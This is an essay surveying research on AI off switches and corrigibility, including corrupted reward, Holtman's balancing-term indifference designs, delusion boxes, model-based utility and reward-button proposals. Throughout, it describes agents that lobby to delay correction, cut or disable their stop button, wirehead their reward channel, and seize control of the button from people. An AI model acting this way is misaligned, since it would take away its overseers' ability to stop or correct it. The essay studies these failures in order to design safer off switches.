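An off switch fits this model if R(s) is 1 when the press event has occurred and R̂(s) is the reading. In a state where a rock is on the button, C_s turns a 0 into a 1. The model fits imperfectly because the agents in the paper try to collect reward, while an agent with a good off switch shouldn't try to get its button pressed. The results about what an agent can learn therefore apply to off switches better than the results about how it will behave.

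The paper's no-free-lunch theorem applies when an agent's designers have ruled out no true reward function and no corruption function. Everitt and colleagues measure performance by regret, which is how much less true reward an agent gets than one that knows which world it is in. They prove that every policy's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst policy. For any world, they construct a second one with true reward 1 − R(s) and a corruption function that exactly hides the change. The agent observes the same rewards in both worlds, but its true rewards in the two add up to 1 at every step, so it can't do better in one without doing equally worse in the other.

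For an off switch, the second world is one where a human press sends a 0 and the absence of a press sends a 1. The designers can dismiss this world because they know how they connected the wire. Everitt and colleagues don't find their theorem surprising, since a model that allows every possible corruption leaves no connection between the true reward and the observed one. The designers have to specify which errors are possible before the agent can learn anything from the signal.

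If the agent doesn't know the camera's error rates, it can't rule out a similar reversal. Suppose rocks cause ten readings in eleven, and the camera reports a hand for 95% of rocks and 2% of people. The agent would get the same data as in the first workshop, where people cause ten in eleven. It needs some reason beyond this data to believe that the software recognises hands.

An agent can still do badly when the errors are limited. In their next result, Everitt and colleagues assume that some states are safe, with observed rewards that are always correct, and that at most q of the other, risky states are corrupt. They also assume that the agent can move around the world easily and that most risky states have a reasonable true reward. For any q above 1, they construct a set of worlds where two Bayesian agents have an average regret close to the maximum (0.99 with 100 risky states). One agent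 maximises observed reward. The other treats observed reward only as evidence about true reward, but it fares no better because it can learn about each state's reward only while it is in that state. The result for this second agent also requires a prior that leads it to prefer one particular state after it has seen them all. These are worst cases in worlds built for the proof, so they don't show how often a real sensor would mislead an agent this badly.

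### Feedback from somewhere else

The paper's solution is decoupled feedback, which lets an agent learn about one state while it is in another. The household robot could ask someone in the kitchen whether standing in the shower is useful, and the short circuit in the shower would not affect the answer.

To see why this works, suppose there are two states, each with a true reward of 0 or 1, and feedback is corrupt in at most one of them. In each state, the agent receives feedback that the first state is worth 0 and the second is worth 1. If either value were wrong, the feedback would have to be corrupt in both states, so the agent can be certain of both values. If the feedback in each state covered only that state's own reward, three of the four possible combinations of rewards would remain.

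In general, Everitt and colleagues prove that an agent can learn every state's true reward in a finite expected time if, for each state, it can get feedback either from at least one safe state or from more than 2q states. In the second case at most q reports are wrong, so the majority is right. The theorem assumes that:

- feedback is corrupt in at most q states, none of them safe;
- whether feedback is corrupt depends on where the agent is when it receives it, not on which state the feedback is about;
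- all other feedback is exactly right;
- the agent can get from any state to any other in a finite expected time.

If at most one observation point is faulty, three are enough to check on a button. If a shared fault, such as a single software flaw, corrupts three points, the agent needs at least seven, and the other four must be sound. Everitt and colleagues observe that if every point is corrupt in a consistent way, the agent cannot tell this apart from a world without corruption.

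A finite time can also be very long. In the proof, the agent moves at random until it has received feedback about every state from every other state that can provide it. With 10 states, 4 actions and a longest expected journey of 3 steps, the bound is about 49 million steps. An agent that explored deliberately would be much faster, but an off switch has to work at once. The model also assumes that a state's true reward stays the same, so the robot can keep gathering feedback about the shower. Each button press, however, happens only once. Decoupled feedback is therefore better suited to learning in advance which conditions make a reading unreliable than to judging a press while it is happening.

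Without decoupled feedback, an agent can still limit the damage by choosing at random among the states whose observed reward is above some threshold, instead of always going to the state with the highest observed reward. If at most 0.1% of states are corrupt and the world is easy in the sense above, its long-run average regret is at most about 0.06. This works because most of the states above the threshold really are good. An agent with one off switch has no similar set of states to choose from, and if it decided at random whether to stop, it would sometimes ignore a genuine press.

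### What more data leave unsettled

Better sensors don't change what the agent's utility term depends on, but the designers might hope the agent could also learn from data what they wanted the signal to mean.

One possible source is people's behaviour. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a person's goals, in the form of a reward function, from what she does. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II (2026)* explains that even unlimited data of this kind leave many reward functions equally well supported. Take any reward function r, attach any number h(s) to each state, and define

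r_h(s, a) = r(s, a) + β Σ h(s′) p(s′ | s, a) − h(s)

Here β is the discount on future reward and p(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a leads from state s to state s′. Over time the added terms cancel except for what the starting state contributes, so a person behaves the same way whether she wants r or r_h.

For example, let β be 0.9, and let h be 5 when a rock is on the button and 0 otherwise. In this workshop, pushing a loose shelf drops a rock on the button. An operator with reward r_h gets an extra 4.5 for pushing the shelf, then loses 0.5 in every later period while the rock stays there. After discounting, the losses total 4.5 and cancel the bonus, so she has no added reason to push the shelf. An agent that watches her can't tell whether her reward includes the bonus and the losses.

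It could find out if it also saw her in a workshop with the shelf bolted to the wall. Pushing the shelf would no longer have any later downside, so an operator with the odd taste would do it all day. More generally, *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning (2026)* reports a proof that behaviour in two sufficiently different environments determines the reward function up to a constant. Richer data can therefore narrow down what people want, provided the agent correctly models how their goals and beliefs produce their behaviour. If that model is wrong, the inferred reward can be wrong even when it fits the behaviour perfectly.

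An agent that may misread the human's actions can also be unable to learn what she wants. Everitt and colleagues describe an agent that, in one state, always observes the human choosing the same action. She may want to stay in that state, or she may want to leave and the agent may be misreading her. Everitt and colleagues choose the probabilities so that both hypotheses predict the same observations. An agent that considers misreading less likely will conclude that she wants to stay, and if that is wrong, nothing it observes will correct it.

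The designers could instead tell the agent directly, by rewarding it when it responds to the signal correctly. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, argue that an idealised agent could always conclude that its designers cared about the reward signal itself, and that no observation can refute this. The Conversation's *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback* illustrates the argument with a box that displays a number and a camera that reads it. The agent's reward equals the number the camera reads. To find out whether its reward follows the box or the camera, the agent could put a piece of paper with a different number between them. The reward would then match the paper, which would count against the designers' intended hypothesis that the reward follows the box. The argument depends on several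 assumptions, including that the agent can interfere with its own feedback.

The same thing could happen with an off switch if a trainer used a log of the button's readings to judge whether each of the agent's stops was correct. When a rock fell on the button, the log would show a 1 and the trainer would mark a stop as correct. The marks would then be evidence that the agent should stop at any reading of 1, not only when a person presses the button.

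## Stopping on every press, whatever caused it

An agent that stops at any reading of 1, whatever caused it, must still have no reason to prevent a 1 or to cause one. Holtman developed a design for this in two papers. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (Holtman, 2019) describes an agent with a stop button. *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function* (Holtman, 2020) replaces the button with an input terminal through which authorised people can send the agent new goals. An off switch is then a terminal that can send only two goals, "work" and "stop".

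### The balancing term

In the 2020 design, the state of the world at each time step has three parts:

- i is the signal that the agent's computer is receiving now.
- p is the signal that it received one step earlier.
- x is everything else, including the people, any rocks and the physical terminal.

The signal is itself a reward function, which gives a score to each change from one x to the next. The agent maximises a fixed reward function R, which refers to whichever signal is arriving. With x′ standing for x at the next time step:

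R = i(x, x′) if i = p
R = i(x, x′) + V_p − V_i if i ≠ p

V_p is the total discounted reward the agent could expect from the current state if it pursued p forever and ignored the terminal. V_i is the same quantity for i. The balancing term, V_p − V_i, appears only when the signal changes, and it exactly offsets the expected reward the agent loses from the change. R depends only on the current state and the next one, so without p the agent would have no record of the change.

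Suppose a machine scores 10 for each hour of work under the "work" signal and 1 for each hour it spends switched off under the "stop" signal. Each hour counts for 0.9 times as much as the hour before. Working forever is worth 10/(1 − 0.9) = 100, and staying off forever is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. When someone presses the button, the balancing term is 100 − 10 = 90. The machine switches off and gets 1 for that hour, plus the 90, plus 0.9 × 10 = 9 for all the hours after it. The total is 100, the same as if nobody had pressed the button.

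Without the balancing term, a press would leave the machine with 10. Working for one more hour first would give it 10 + 0.9 × 10 = 19, so it would accept a loss of up to 9 to delay the press by an hour.

The balancing term also applies when someone releases the button. It is then 10 − 100 = −90, so going back to work is worth 10 − 90 + 0.9 × 100 = 10, the same as staying off. A machine that has stopped because a rock is on its button therefore neither gains nor loses if someone lifts the rock off.

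### What Holtman proved

Holtman proves that this agent always takes the same action as an agent that pursues the current signal i and assumes the signal will never change.

When the agent compares its possible actions, the balancing term doesn't affect the choice, because it depends only on the current state and so adds the same amount to every option. The choice depends on the immediate reward i(x, x′) and the value of the next state. Holtman shows by induction that the value of any state to this agent is V_p, its value under the previous signal. In the next state, the previous signal will be the current i, provided that the terminal passes it on correctly. The agent therefore judges the whole future by the current signal, whatever signal comes next.

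The other property is that the agent is indifferent to who or what controls the future signals. Holtman compares two worlds that differ only in how the next signal comes about. In world k, where k is 1 or 2, the probability of the next state after action a is

P_k(i′p′x′ | ipx, a) = S_k(i′ | ipx, a) × X(x′ | ipx, a)

if p′ = i, and 0 otherwise. S₁ and S₂ are the two rules for the signal, and X is the rule for everything else, which both worlds share. Holtman proves that the agent acts identically in both worlds if X does not depend on i or p. This is the shielding condition. It means that changing the signal inside the agent's computer affects the rest of the world only through what the agent then does.

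The proof relies on the agent planning as if the signal will never change. Its plans therefore depend only on the current signal and on how x develops. The probabilities of the possible next signals appear in the calculation only as a sum, which equals 1, so they don't affect the plans.

### Why the agent treats a rock like a person

In a hypothetical workshop, an engineer sometimes presses a button and rocks sometimes fall on a metal plate beside it. The agent's signal wire runs from the button in one possible world and from the plate in another. The engineer and the rocks behave identically in both worlds, so only the rule for the signal differs.

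Holtman's result then applies directly, and the agent makes the same plans in both worlds. Like the agent in Soares and colleagues' model, it won't use resources to build a fence against rocks. It also won't use them to keep the engineer away from the button or to knock a rock onto the plate. This holds even if rocks fall every hour and the engineer presses the button once a year.

The agent also responds the same way, because the signal is the same function whether the engineer or a rock pressed the button. Once "stop" arrives, the agent acts as if stopping had always been its only goal. The rock is still part of x, so it might affect how the agent shuts down, for example if a robot has to lower its arm without hitting the rock. It doesn't affect whether the agent shuts down unless the designers write a "stop" function that mentions rocks. They would then have to define "rock", which this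 design otherwise lets them avoid.

The 90 that compensates the agent exists only in its own calculation, so it doesn't compensate the owner for work lost to a false stop.

An indifferent agent can also be careless with its own button. In one simulation, Holtman gave the 2019 agent two extra actions, one that pressed the button and one that disabled it. The agent left the button alone when these actions reduced the factory's output for that step by 1%, was indifferent when they didn't affect output, and chose to press or disable the button when they raised output by 1%. By the same reasoning, the agent would knock a rock onto its button if a slightly faster way to work had that side effect.

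Holtman's remedy is to make it hard for the agent to press or disable the button. In one of his designs, a remote centre regularly sends signed messages that permit the agent to keep working, and the agent's computer treats a gap in the messages as a press. To disable this switch, the agent would have to crack the encryption or steal the centre's key. The design has no physical button, but a rock that cut the cable carrying the messages would stop the agent, and so would a power failure at the centre.

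### The car factory

Holtman tested his designs in a simulated world where an agent runs a car factory for 25 time steps. In the 2020 version, the agent at first gets a reward of 2 for each petrol car and 1 for each electric car. After its sixth action, the people decide they no longer want petrol cars and use the terminal to change the reward for each of them to −2.

In each step the agent can build 10 petrol cars, build 10 electric cars, or build 9 petrol cars and use the remaining resources to lobby the people to delay their decision. The agent's lobbying power is the number of time steps by which one lobbying action delays the decision. Lobbying means building one fewer petrol car, which lowers the agent's reward by 2. The change of signal reduces its reward from 20 per step to 10, so the agent often gains more from a delay than it loses by lobbying.

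Without the balancing term, the agent lobbied at every lobbying power above 0 that Holtman tried. At powers of 2 and 5, the people never made the change. With the balancing term, the agent did not lobby at any of these settings. It built petrol cars until the signal changed and electric cars afterwards. If the people later asked for petrol cars again, it would not try to stop them.

Designers could try to get the same result by choosing the rewards in advance. In the 2019 version of the factory, the agent could also lobby for an earlier press. When Holtman set the reward for an electric car after the press to 1.5, the agent lobbied for delay. At 2.5 it lobbied for an earlier press, and it left the people alone only at 2. The designers would have to find this exact balance before switching the agent on. Holtman credits Stuart Armstrong, who introduced indifference methods, with the insight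 that the agent can calculate the balance itself when the button goes down.

Holtman also compared his correction with the one in Soares and colleagues' model, which uses what the agent would expect to get if nobody pressed the button. If the agent is certain that someone is about to press it, that condition has probability 0 and the expectation is undefined. Agents in Holtman's simulator are routinely certain of this. His balancing term avoids the problem because it calculates what the agent could achieve by pursuing each goal from its actual state.

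Holtman's simulator also reproduced the mechanical arm from Soares and colleagues' coin example. If the agent gambles and wins, it makes 20 cars instead of the usual 10. If it loses, it makes none and the arm presses the button. An agent with a correction based on that of Soares and colleagues gambled even when its chance of winning was 0.3. Holtman's 2019 agent refused at 0.4, was indifferent at 0.5 and gambled at 0.6, because it considered only the odds and ignored the arm.

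Holtman's correction thus removes the reason to build the arm, but doesn't stop the agent from using one that takes no resources. When the chance of winning is 0.5 or higher, the agent can end up causing its own button to be pressed, which Holtman counts as a failure. He argues that an agent that could gamble without an arm would not build one if building it took significant resources.

### When people react to a broken button

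The agent began lobbying again when Holtman let the people respond to a terminal that seemed to have failed. In this version of the factory, people who have asked for electric cars but keep getting petrol cars conclude that something is broken. After about three steps, they attack the factory and disable the equipment for making petrol cars. The agent can lobby to delay the attack.

The attack never happens in the real run, because the agent obeys the terminal. But the agent plans as if its signal will never change, so it imagines a future where the people use the terminal, see no result and attack. Delaying their use of the terminal delays the imagined attack, which can make lobbying worthwhile.

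| Lobbying power | No balancing term | With balancing term | With balancing term, people may attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | no lobbying | no lobbying | no lobbying |
| 0.2 | lobbies | no lobbying | no lobbying |
| 0.4 to 0.8 | lobbies | no lobbying | lobbies |
| 1 | lobbies | no lobbying | no lobbying |
| 2 and 5 | lobbies; the change never comes | no lobbying | no lobbying |

At lobbying powers of 1 and above, the agent still imagines itself lobbying, but only after the people have used the terminal. By then the real agent is building electric cars, so the lobbying never happens. Holtman finds it encouraging that the safety layer works better as the agent becomes more powerful. But the result comes from one toy world with one kind of human reaction, so it is weak evidence about powerful agents in general. Holtman also says it is unclear whether designers can fully remove the remaining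 incentive in all real cases.

This result also limits the claim that the agent treats a rock like a person. In the example of the button and the plate, only the wiring changed, but when a rock hits the button instead of the engineer, the rest of the world changes too. In the agent's imagined future, an engineer whose press has no effect may come back with an axe. When a rock has no effect, nobody has tried to stop the agent, so nobody has the same reason to attack it. The agent could therefore have a reason to keep the engineer away from the button but no reason to keep rocks off it.

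*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (Holtman, 2021), a later paper, shows another way for this to happen. It drops the balancing term and has the agent plan in a model where the current signal lasts forever. This agent behaves exactly like the 2020 one, but its reasoning is easier to follow. Holtman also designs an agent that plans as if its stop button did nothing, and suggests that if its goal were to make paperclips, it might consider threatening to kill people unless they helped. If its model of people is accurate, it will predict that the threats work better once it has blocked their access to the button. This gives it a reason to block the button even though it expects a press to have no effect on it.

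### Planning as if nothing will change

Holtman compares the agent to a government office that keeps approving grants under an old policy until the day the new one takes effect, even though its staff know the change is coming. This "bureaucratic blindness", as he calls it, keeps the agent from lobbying but also leads to waste. In one of his simulations, the agent could pause production at step 6 to build equipment that would raise its output from 10 petrol cars per step to 16. It did so, but the people then changed the signal immediately, and the agent never used the equipment.

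The agent also neglects anything it will need only after the signal changes. In another simulation, the equipment for electric cars would break at step 10 unless the agent did maintenance at step 3. The agent's goal at step 3 was still petrol cars, so it skipped the maintenance. After the signal changed, it built electric cars for three steps and then stood idle. For an off switch, the neglected equipment might be a brake or a backup battery that the agent needs only for stopping safely.

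Holtman fixed this by adding a penalty of 10,000 to the petrol-car function whenever the value the factory could still earn from electric cars fell below 5. The agent then did the maintenance. Designers have to think of such penalties themselves, either for one capability at a time or for a broad set of possible future goals.

The agent never plans for a stop, which would do more harm in a workshop where rocks often fall on the button. It might start a ten-hour process that any interruption would ruin, even if a rock pressed the button every hour.

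### What the proofs leave out

Holtman's indifference result concerns the signal inside the agent's computer. The physical terminal belongs to x, and the agent may well have a use for it. A paperclip maker could melt it down for metal, or a factory could take it apart to repair a sensor. People would then lose their off switch, even though the agent only wanted the materials. Holtman suggests putting the terminal far from the factory and giving the agent a steady supply of spare parts and scrap metal closer by.

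The shielding condition can also fail. While writing his 2019 proof, Holtman found that he needed a similar condition, so he asked whether an agent could gain by breaking it. He found that it could, by building a device that reads the agent's reward function and obstructs the agent if it finds the bare "stop" function there. The real agent's reward function always contains both goals, so the device activates only in the imagined future that the agent uses to work out V_i.

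In the machine example, suppose such a device lowered the imagined value of staying off from 10 to 4. The balancing term would rise from 90 to 96, but the machine would still actually get 10 from staying off. A press would then be worth 106 to the machine, compared with 100 for no press, so the machine would have a reason to get its button pressed, whether by an engineer or a rock. In Holtman's simulations, the agent built the device and also lobbied for an earlier press.

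Holtman solved this by changing how the agent calculates the balancing term, so that the imagined world contains the agent's full reward function and the device has nothing to react to. For an agent that learns, he builds the shielding condition into the model it plans with. The part of the model that predicts x doesn't receive i or p as inputs, so the agent can't make plans that depend on such a device. The agent is then indifferent to who controls the signal from the moment someone switches it on, even if the real terminal has no shielding.

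All of this requires the agent's computer to stay intact. In Holtman's sample factory, the computer is in a separate building. Sensors monitor the five metres around it, and the agent gets a penalty if anything enters that space. The penalty deters the agent only if it correctly predicts that its actions will set off the sensors.

### How far the design answers Turner

Turner objects that the proofs presuppose a variable for the press, which is a fair criticism of the 2019 paper. Its reward function uses functions such as *button_just_pressed(x)*, which take a state of the world and return true or false. Holtman explicitly assumes that these functions are correct and that each returns a single value, not a probability. If x is the internal state of a learned model, somebody has to write *button_just_pressed* for that model, and the proofs don't show how.

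The 2020 design largely removes this difficulty in reading the signal. The signal i is separate from x, and in the learning version the agent's computer copies it directly from the input line at each step. Nobody has to find it in the agent's learned model, so an error in that model about where the button is would not change i. The agent doesn't need to predict presses either. Holtman states, without giving a proof, that it would behave the same if it assumed the next signal will match the current one.

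Holtman was therefore right that a binary input is easy to pick out, and his design needs little more from the signal. He chose the design partly for this reason, arguing that nobody can build a sensor that clearly detects when an agent is manipulating people, whereas his layer needs only input signals that "can easily be implemented".

The agent's goals still depend on x. A "work" function that rewards petrol cars needs some quantity in the learned model that tracks petrol cars, and a "stop" function has to describe what stopping looks like. Holtman avoids most of this in his 2021 stop-button design, where the agent sends an empty command at every step after a press. Empty commands are as easy for an engineer to identify as the input bit. But they may not stop a vehicle safely in traffic, and they don't stop other agents that the agent has already built.

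The 2021 paper also proposes a test for whether a learned model is grounded. The designers write a function that extracts predicted sensor readings from the model, and check that these closely match the real sensors' readings. An off switch's bit could be one of those readings. But a model that predicted every 1 correctly would pass the test for that bit even if it attributed every press to a rock.

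Holtman's design doesn't answer Turner's question about AIXI, and Holtman didn't intend it to. If the designers later decide that a child's press shouldn't count, they can't exclude it by changing how the agent responds to i, because a child's press and an operator's press produce the same i.

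## Tying the utility term to an event in the world model

Designers who want an operator's press to count but not a child's need a utility term that depends on the press event. The agent never observes this event, so the term has to use the probability that the agent's world model assigns to it.

Let y be the reading, and let e be 1 if a person has pressed the button to stop the agent and 0 otherwise. Let u(x, a) be the payoff for action a, where x is 1 for a press and 0 for no press. Two agents can share these payoffs and differ only in what they use for x:

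reading agent: U(h, a) = u(y, a)
event agent: U(h, a) = P(e = 1 | h) u(1, a) + P(e = 0 | h) u(0, a)

Here h is everything the agent has observed and done so far, including the latest reading.

### A plan to cut the wire

Suppose an agent scores 10 for a day's work if nobody presses the button and 4 for stopping if somebody does. It scores 0 for working after a press or stopping without one. The chance of a press tomorrow is 0.2, and there are no rocks or faults. Tonight the agent could cut the wire, which would lower its score by 0.5 and leave the reading at 0.

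If the wire stays intact, both agents stop when the reading is 1, and both expect a utility of 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 4 = 8.8. If the reading agent cuts the wire, it is certain the reading will be 0, so it expects 10 − 0.5 = 9.5. If the event agent cuts the wire, it learns nothing from a reading that is always 0, so its probability of a press stays at 0.2. It then does best to keep working, which gives an expected utility of 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8, or 7.5 after subtracting 0.5 for cutting the wire.

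| Plan | Reading agent | Event agent |
|---|---|---|
| Leave everything alone | 8.8 | 8.8 |
| Cut the wire | 9.5 | 7.5 |
| Lock the door to the room with the button | 9.5 | 9.5 |

The event agent leaves the wire alone only if its model accounts for the cut. Suppose the designers supply P(e = 1 | h) from a detector whose only input is the readings and which they trained while the wire was intact. The world model predicts that the reading will stay at 0 after the cut, and the detector treats a 0 as proof that nobody pressed the button. The plan now scores 9.5, so the agent cuts the wire. The agent also cuts the wire if the variable the designers labelled e actually tracks the voltage at the agent's computer, because the cut keeps that voltage at 0.

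Locking the door helps both agents because it prevents the press as well as the reading. If e stood for the operator's decision to stop the agent, locking the door would no longer help the event agent, because the operator could still decide to stop it even if she couldn't tell it so, but talking her out of the decision would. A utility term about the event removes a reason to tamper with the signal, but the agent still has a reason to influence the event. Designers would have to remove that reason separately, for example with a balancing term like Holtman's.

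### The delusion box

Cutting a wire is one of many ways for an agent to control its own input. *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) represents all of them with a delusion box, a device between the world and the agent that alters the agent's observations. The agent chooses the program d that the box runs. When the world outputs an observation oᵉ, the agent receives o = d(oᵉ).

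Suppose an agent maximises reward, which is a number between 0 and 1 in its observations, and gives probability P to the existence of a box it can program to output a 1 at every step. Using the box then has an expected reward of at least P per step. If the agent doesn't use it, it expects an average reward of r̄ if the box exists and at most 1 if it doesn't, so at most P r̄ + (1 − P) overall. The agent will therefore start using the box once P exceeds 1/(2 − r̄), if not before. This threshold is about 0.67 for an agent that averages 0.5 without the box, and about 0.91 for one that averages 0.9.

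Ring and Orseau argue that an agent with a goal defined by its observations and an agent that tries to predict its observations would both use the box too. Of the four kinds of agent they consider, only one that tries to learn as much as possible would not use it constantly, because it can't learn anything from a feed it wrote itself. They don't fully prove these claims. The wiki article *Delusion Box* notes that Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI alignment, had earlier argued that AIXI would find ways to control its reward channel.

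Ring and Orseau also consider a special case in which the world can replace the agent's program with a useless one. In this case, the ideal reward-maximising agent behaves exactly like an agent whose only task is to survive, because the box gives it full reward while its program runs and only a shutdown can reduce that reward.

Tom Everitt and Marcus Hutter described the same kind of tampering in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016). Their function d_s, which depends on the state s of the world, turns the reward people intend into the reward the agent observes. It is much like the corruption function in Everitt and colleagues' later work.

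For an off switch, d_s maps e to the reading, and cutting the wire produces a state where d_s(0) = d_s(1) = 0. The reading agent likes this state because the reading is always 0, while the event agent dislikes it because the reading no longer depends on e.

### Utility from a learned model

The event agent's formula is a simple case of one that Bill Hibbard proposed in answer to Ring and Orseau. Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, has the agent first infer a model q of its environment from its history h and then compute utility from the model's internal states:

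u(h) = Σ_z P(z | h, q) u_q(h, z)

Each z is one possible history of the model's internal states. When utility depends on a single true-or-false variable, the sum has only two terms. Hibbard got the idea from his own motives. His dogs were out of sight as he wrote, but he believed they were resting in the kitchen, and he cared about the dogs themselves rather than his view of them.

Hibbard tested the idea on a world with three true-or-false variables. The agent observes two of them and scores 1 whenever its action matches the third. The variables follow a fixed pattern, with a 1% chance of a break at each step. The agent can overwrite both of its observations, which amounts to having a delusion box. Overwriting them would not change the hidden variable, but the agent would no longer notice breaks in the pattern, so its guesses would get worse. Hibbard shows that the agent therefore leaves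 its observations alone. In his other example, the agent must predict a variable it observes. It averages 0.875 if it keeps watching and 0.5 if it feeds itself false observations.

Hibbard acknowledges that two examples don't prove that a broad class of agents would behave this way. He also notes that the agent keeps its observations accurate only because it needs them. In a world without chance, an agent with an accurate model could predict everything and would have no reason to keep observing.

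This matters for an off switch because people rarely use one. In the wire example, the intact wire was worth 8.8 − 8 = 0.8 to the event agent. In general, it is worth 4 times the probability of a press, so if people press the button on 1 day in 1,000, it is worth 0.004 a day. The agent would use the wire for something else if that gained it 0.01 a day, and would then miss the press when it came. The designers could give a missed stop a much larger penalty in u, but the agent would still protect the wire only up to what it expects the information to be worth.

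The designers must also write the utility function before the agent has learned its model. If they knew the whole environment, as in chess, they could supply the model themselves and define the function in terms of it. They couldn't define a utility function of this kind at all for an environment they knew nothing about. Hibbard places the physical world between these extremes. In his approach, designers write specifications, such as text or images, and the agent later looks for matches in its model. In the example with the hidden variable, the specification identifies the variable only as the one the agent doesn't observe. The match would fail if the model contained no such variable or more than one.

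Hibbard assumes that an algorithm for this matching exists but doesn't describe one. Matching is easy in his world, which has only three variables. For an off switch, a specification like "the thing that makes the reading 1" would match the voltage, the button's position and the operator's decision. Even a correct match is useful only if the rest of the model is accurate. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard's shorter account, gives the example of someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer and shoots himself while trying to dry his hair.

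Designers could instead teach by example, but they would face the same ambiguity. Yudkowsky (2016), in *Identifying causal goal concepts from sensory data*, imagines a teacher who shows an AI strawberries through a webcam. The teacher means the strawberry that caused the image, but the AI receives only pixels. It might learn a goal about pixels and satisfy it by putting a picture of a strawberry in front of the webcam.

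Yudkowsky suggests a small version of the problem. Researchers would build a system that has a causal model of its environment and can form concepts about any part of it, including its own sense data. The system could also fool its senses. The researchers would then have to show that it pursues the goal in its environment even when it could fool its senses instead. Yudkowsky considers even this version pretty difficult.

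### An experiment to find where reward comes from

An agent could also learn its utility function. Hibbard describes a 2011 proposal by Daniel Dewey in which the agent has a pool of possible utility functions, each with a probability that depends on what the agent has observed. For an off switch, the pool might contain one function that counts readings and another that counts operators' presses. Dewey proposed this because he expected an agent that only maximises reward to change its environment to get the reward, whether or not it did what its designers intended.

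Cohen, Hutter and Osborne consider an agent that must choose similarly between hypotheses about reward. In the box-and-camera example, the distant hypothesis is that reward follows the number on the box, and the near hypothesis is that it follows the number the camera reads.

The agent has good reason to test the two hypotheses by holding a paper with a 1 on it in front of the camera. Suppose ordinary work earns 0.8 per step out of a possible 1, the agent has 1,000 steps left, and the test takes one step. If the near hypothesis is true, the agent can leave the paper there and gain an extra 0.2 per step, or 200 in total. If the distant hypothesis is true, it loses at most 0.8 and goes back to work. The test is worth making if the agent gives the near hypothesis a probability above about 0.4%. If reward does follow the camera, the agent then has a reason to keep control of the camera and stop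 people from removing the paper.

An agent whose trainers reward it for stopping correctly could run the same kind of test by dropping a rock on its own button. If it stops and gets the reward, then the reward depends on the button's reading rather than on a person pressing it.

Cohen and his co-authors rely on these assumptions:

- The agent is at least as good as people at thinking of hypotheses about its environment.
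- It plans rationally under uncertainty and takes into account what it could learn from an action.
- It has no strong built-in bias towards the distant hypothesis.
- The test is cheap whichever hypothesis is true.
- An agent with enough different actions available can probably find some way to intervene in its reward, unless theory rules that out.
- A sufficiently advanced agent will probably beat less capable opponents if winning is possible, which here means that people could not take back control.

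Designers might try to avoid the conclusion by dropping the assumption about bias. They could build in a strong preference for the distant hypothesis, or write the utility term themselves, as Hibbard suggests, so that the agent never has to infer it from reward. Either way, they need a description of the distant event that the agent can match to something in its model. The argument is therefore strongest against designers who hope reward alone will supply that description.

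Another reply is that a trained agent may come to want whatever it noticed just before the reward arrived, rather than treat reward as a quantity to maximise.

### An agent that wants a button pressed

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, develops this idea in *Reward button alignment* (2025). He considers a future AI that learns roughly as he thinks the human brain does. It has a world model, a value function that estimates how good a situation is, and a credit assignment process that raises the estimate for whatever came before a reward. The programmers connect the AI's reward to a physical button on a wall and promise to press it if the AI does a certain job.

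Byrnes thinks this would reliably produce an AI that wants people to press the button, if the programmers meet some conditions. They should wait until the AI understands the world fairly well, then press the button a few times so that the AI experiences the reward, since telling it about the button is not enough. They should also remove or weaken its other drives and give it a video feed so that it sees each press. The press is then easy to notice and comes immediately before every reward, so credit assignment easily attaches value to it.

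On this account, the agent values an event in its world model even though nobody wrote a utility term for it. The programmers influence which event it values by choosing what the agent sees and when. Byrnes expects that if they hid the button and rewarded an AI for good emails, the AI would find sending a good email satisfying.

But the training doesn't determine which event the agent wants. Byrnes considers what the AI would do if it escaped human control. It might force people to press the button, drug them so that they want to press it, be satisfied with a robot that presses it, or build more buttons. He finds this hard to predict because the value function has to generalise to situations unlike those in training. One commenter doubted that the AI would keep wanting presses at all, and suggested it might instead seek the internal state that a press produces, or something more extreme along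 the same lines.

Byrnes calls the plan terrible, since a capable enough AI would try to seize the button. He discusses it partly because he expects people to be tempted to try it. A reward button is also the reverse of an off switch, because its designers want the agent to care about getting it pressed. Such an agent would still weaken the argument about near and distant hypotheses, since an agent attached to the sight of a hand on a button has no particular reason to experiment with the wire behind it. It is an open question how far that attachment would survive as the agent learned more about the wire.

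Byrnes quotes an older idea from Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) that is closer to a utility term about an event. Bostrom imagined an AI whose final goal is that nobody ever presses a certain red button in a bunker. The button could be made of Play-Doh and connected to nothing, and the AI would never have to find out whether anyone pressed it. Byrnes objects that nobody today knows how to give an AI such a goal directly.

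### Two subagents with opposite beliefs

Some proposals keep a utility term about the button and try to remove the agent's reason to influence it. The alignment researchers John Wentworth and David Lorell suggest building the agent from two subagents. Using the utility functions from Soares and colleagues' model, where Uₙ rewards normal work and Uₛ rewards shutting down, the subagents maximise:

working subagent: E[Uₙ | do(button = unpressed), observations]
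shutdown subagent: E[Uₛ | do(button = pressed), observations]

As in Carey and Everitt's definition, the "do" sets the button's state directly, overriding whatever would normally cause it. So the working subagent plans as though the button will stay up no matter what anyone does, and the shutdown subagent plans as though it will go down no matter what. The agent takes an action only if both subagents agree to it, and otherwise takes some default action.

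Before the button's state is known, the subagents make a bet. If the button goes down, the shutdown subagent takes control, and if it stays up, the working subagent does. Each is sure it will win, so each expects to gain control and lose nothing. Until the button's state is known, they can take only actions that both consider at least as good as the default. If the working subagent proposes building a successor that ignores the button, the shutdown subagent vetoes the proposal.

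The "do" also removes the reason to build the mechanical arm in Soares and colleagues' coin example. Setting the button to unpressed from outside gives no evidence about the coin, which still lands tails half the time, so the working subagent expects a utility of 5 with or without the arm.

Neither subagent has an incentive to cut the wire, either. Each expects the button to end up in the state that favours it, so each expects to do better if the agent reads the button accurately.

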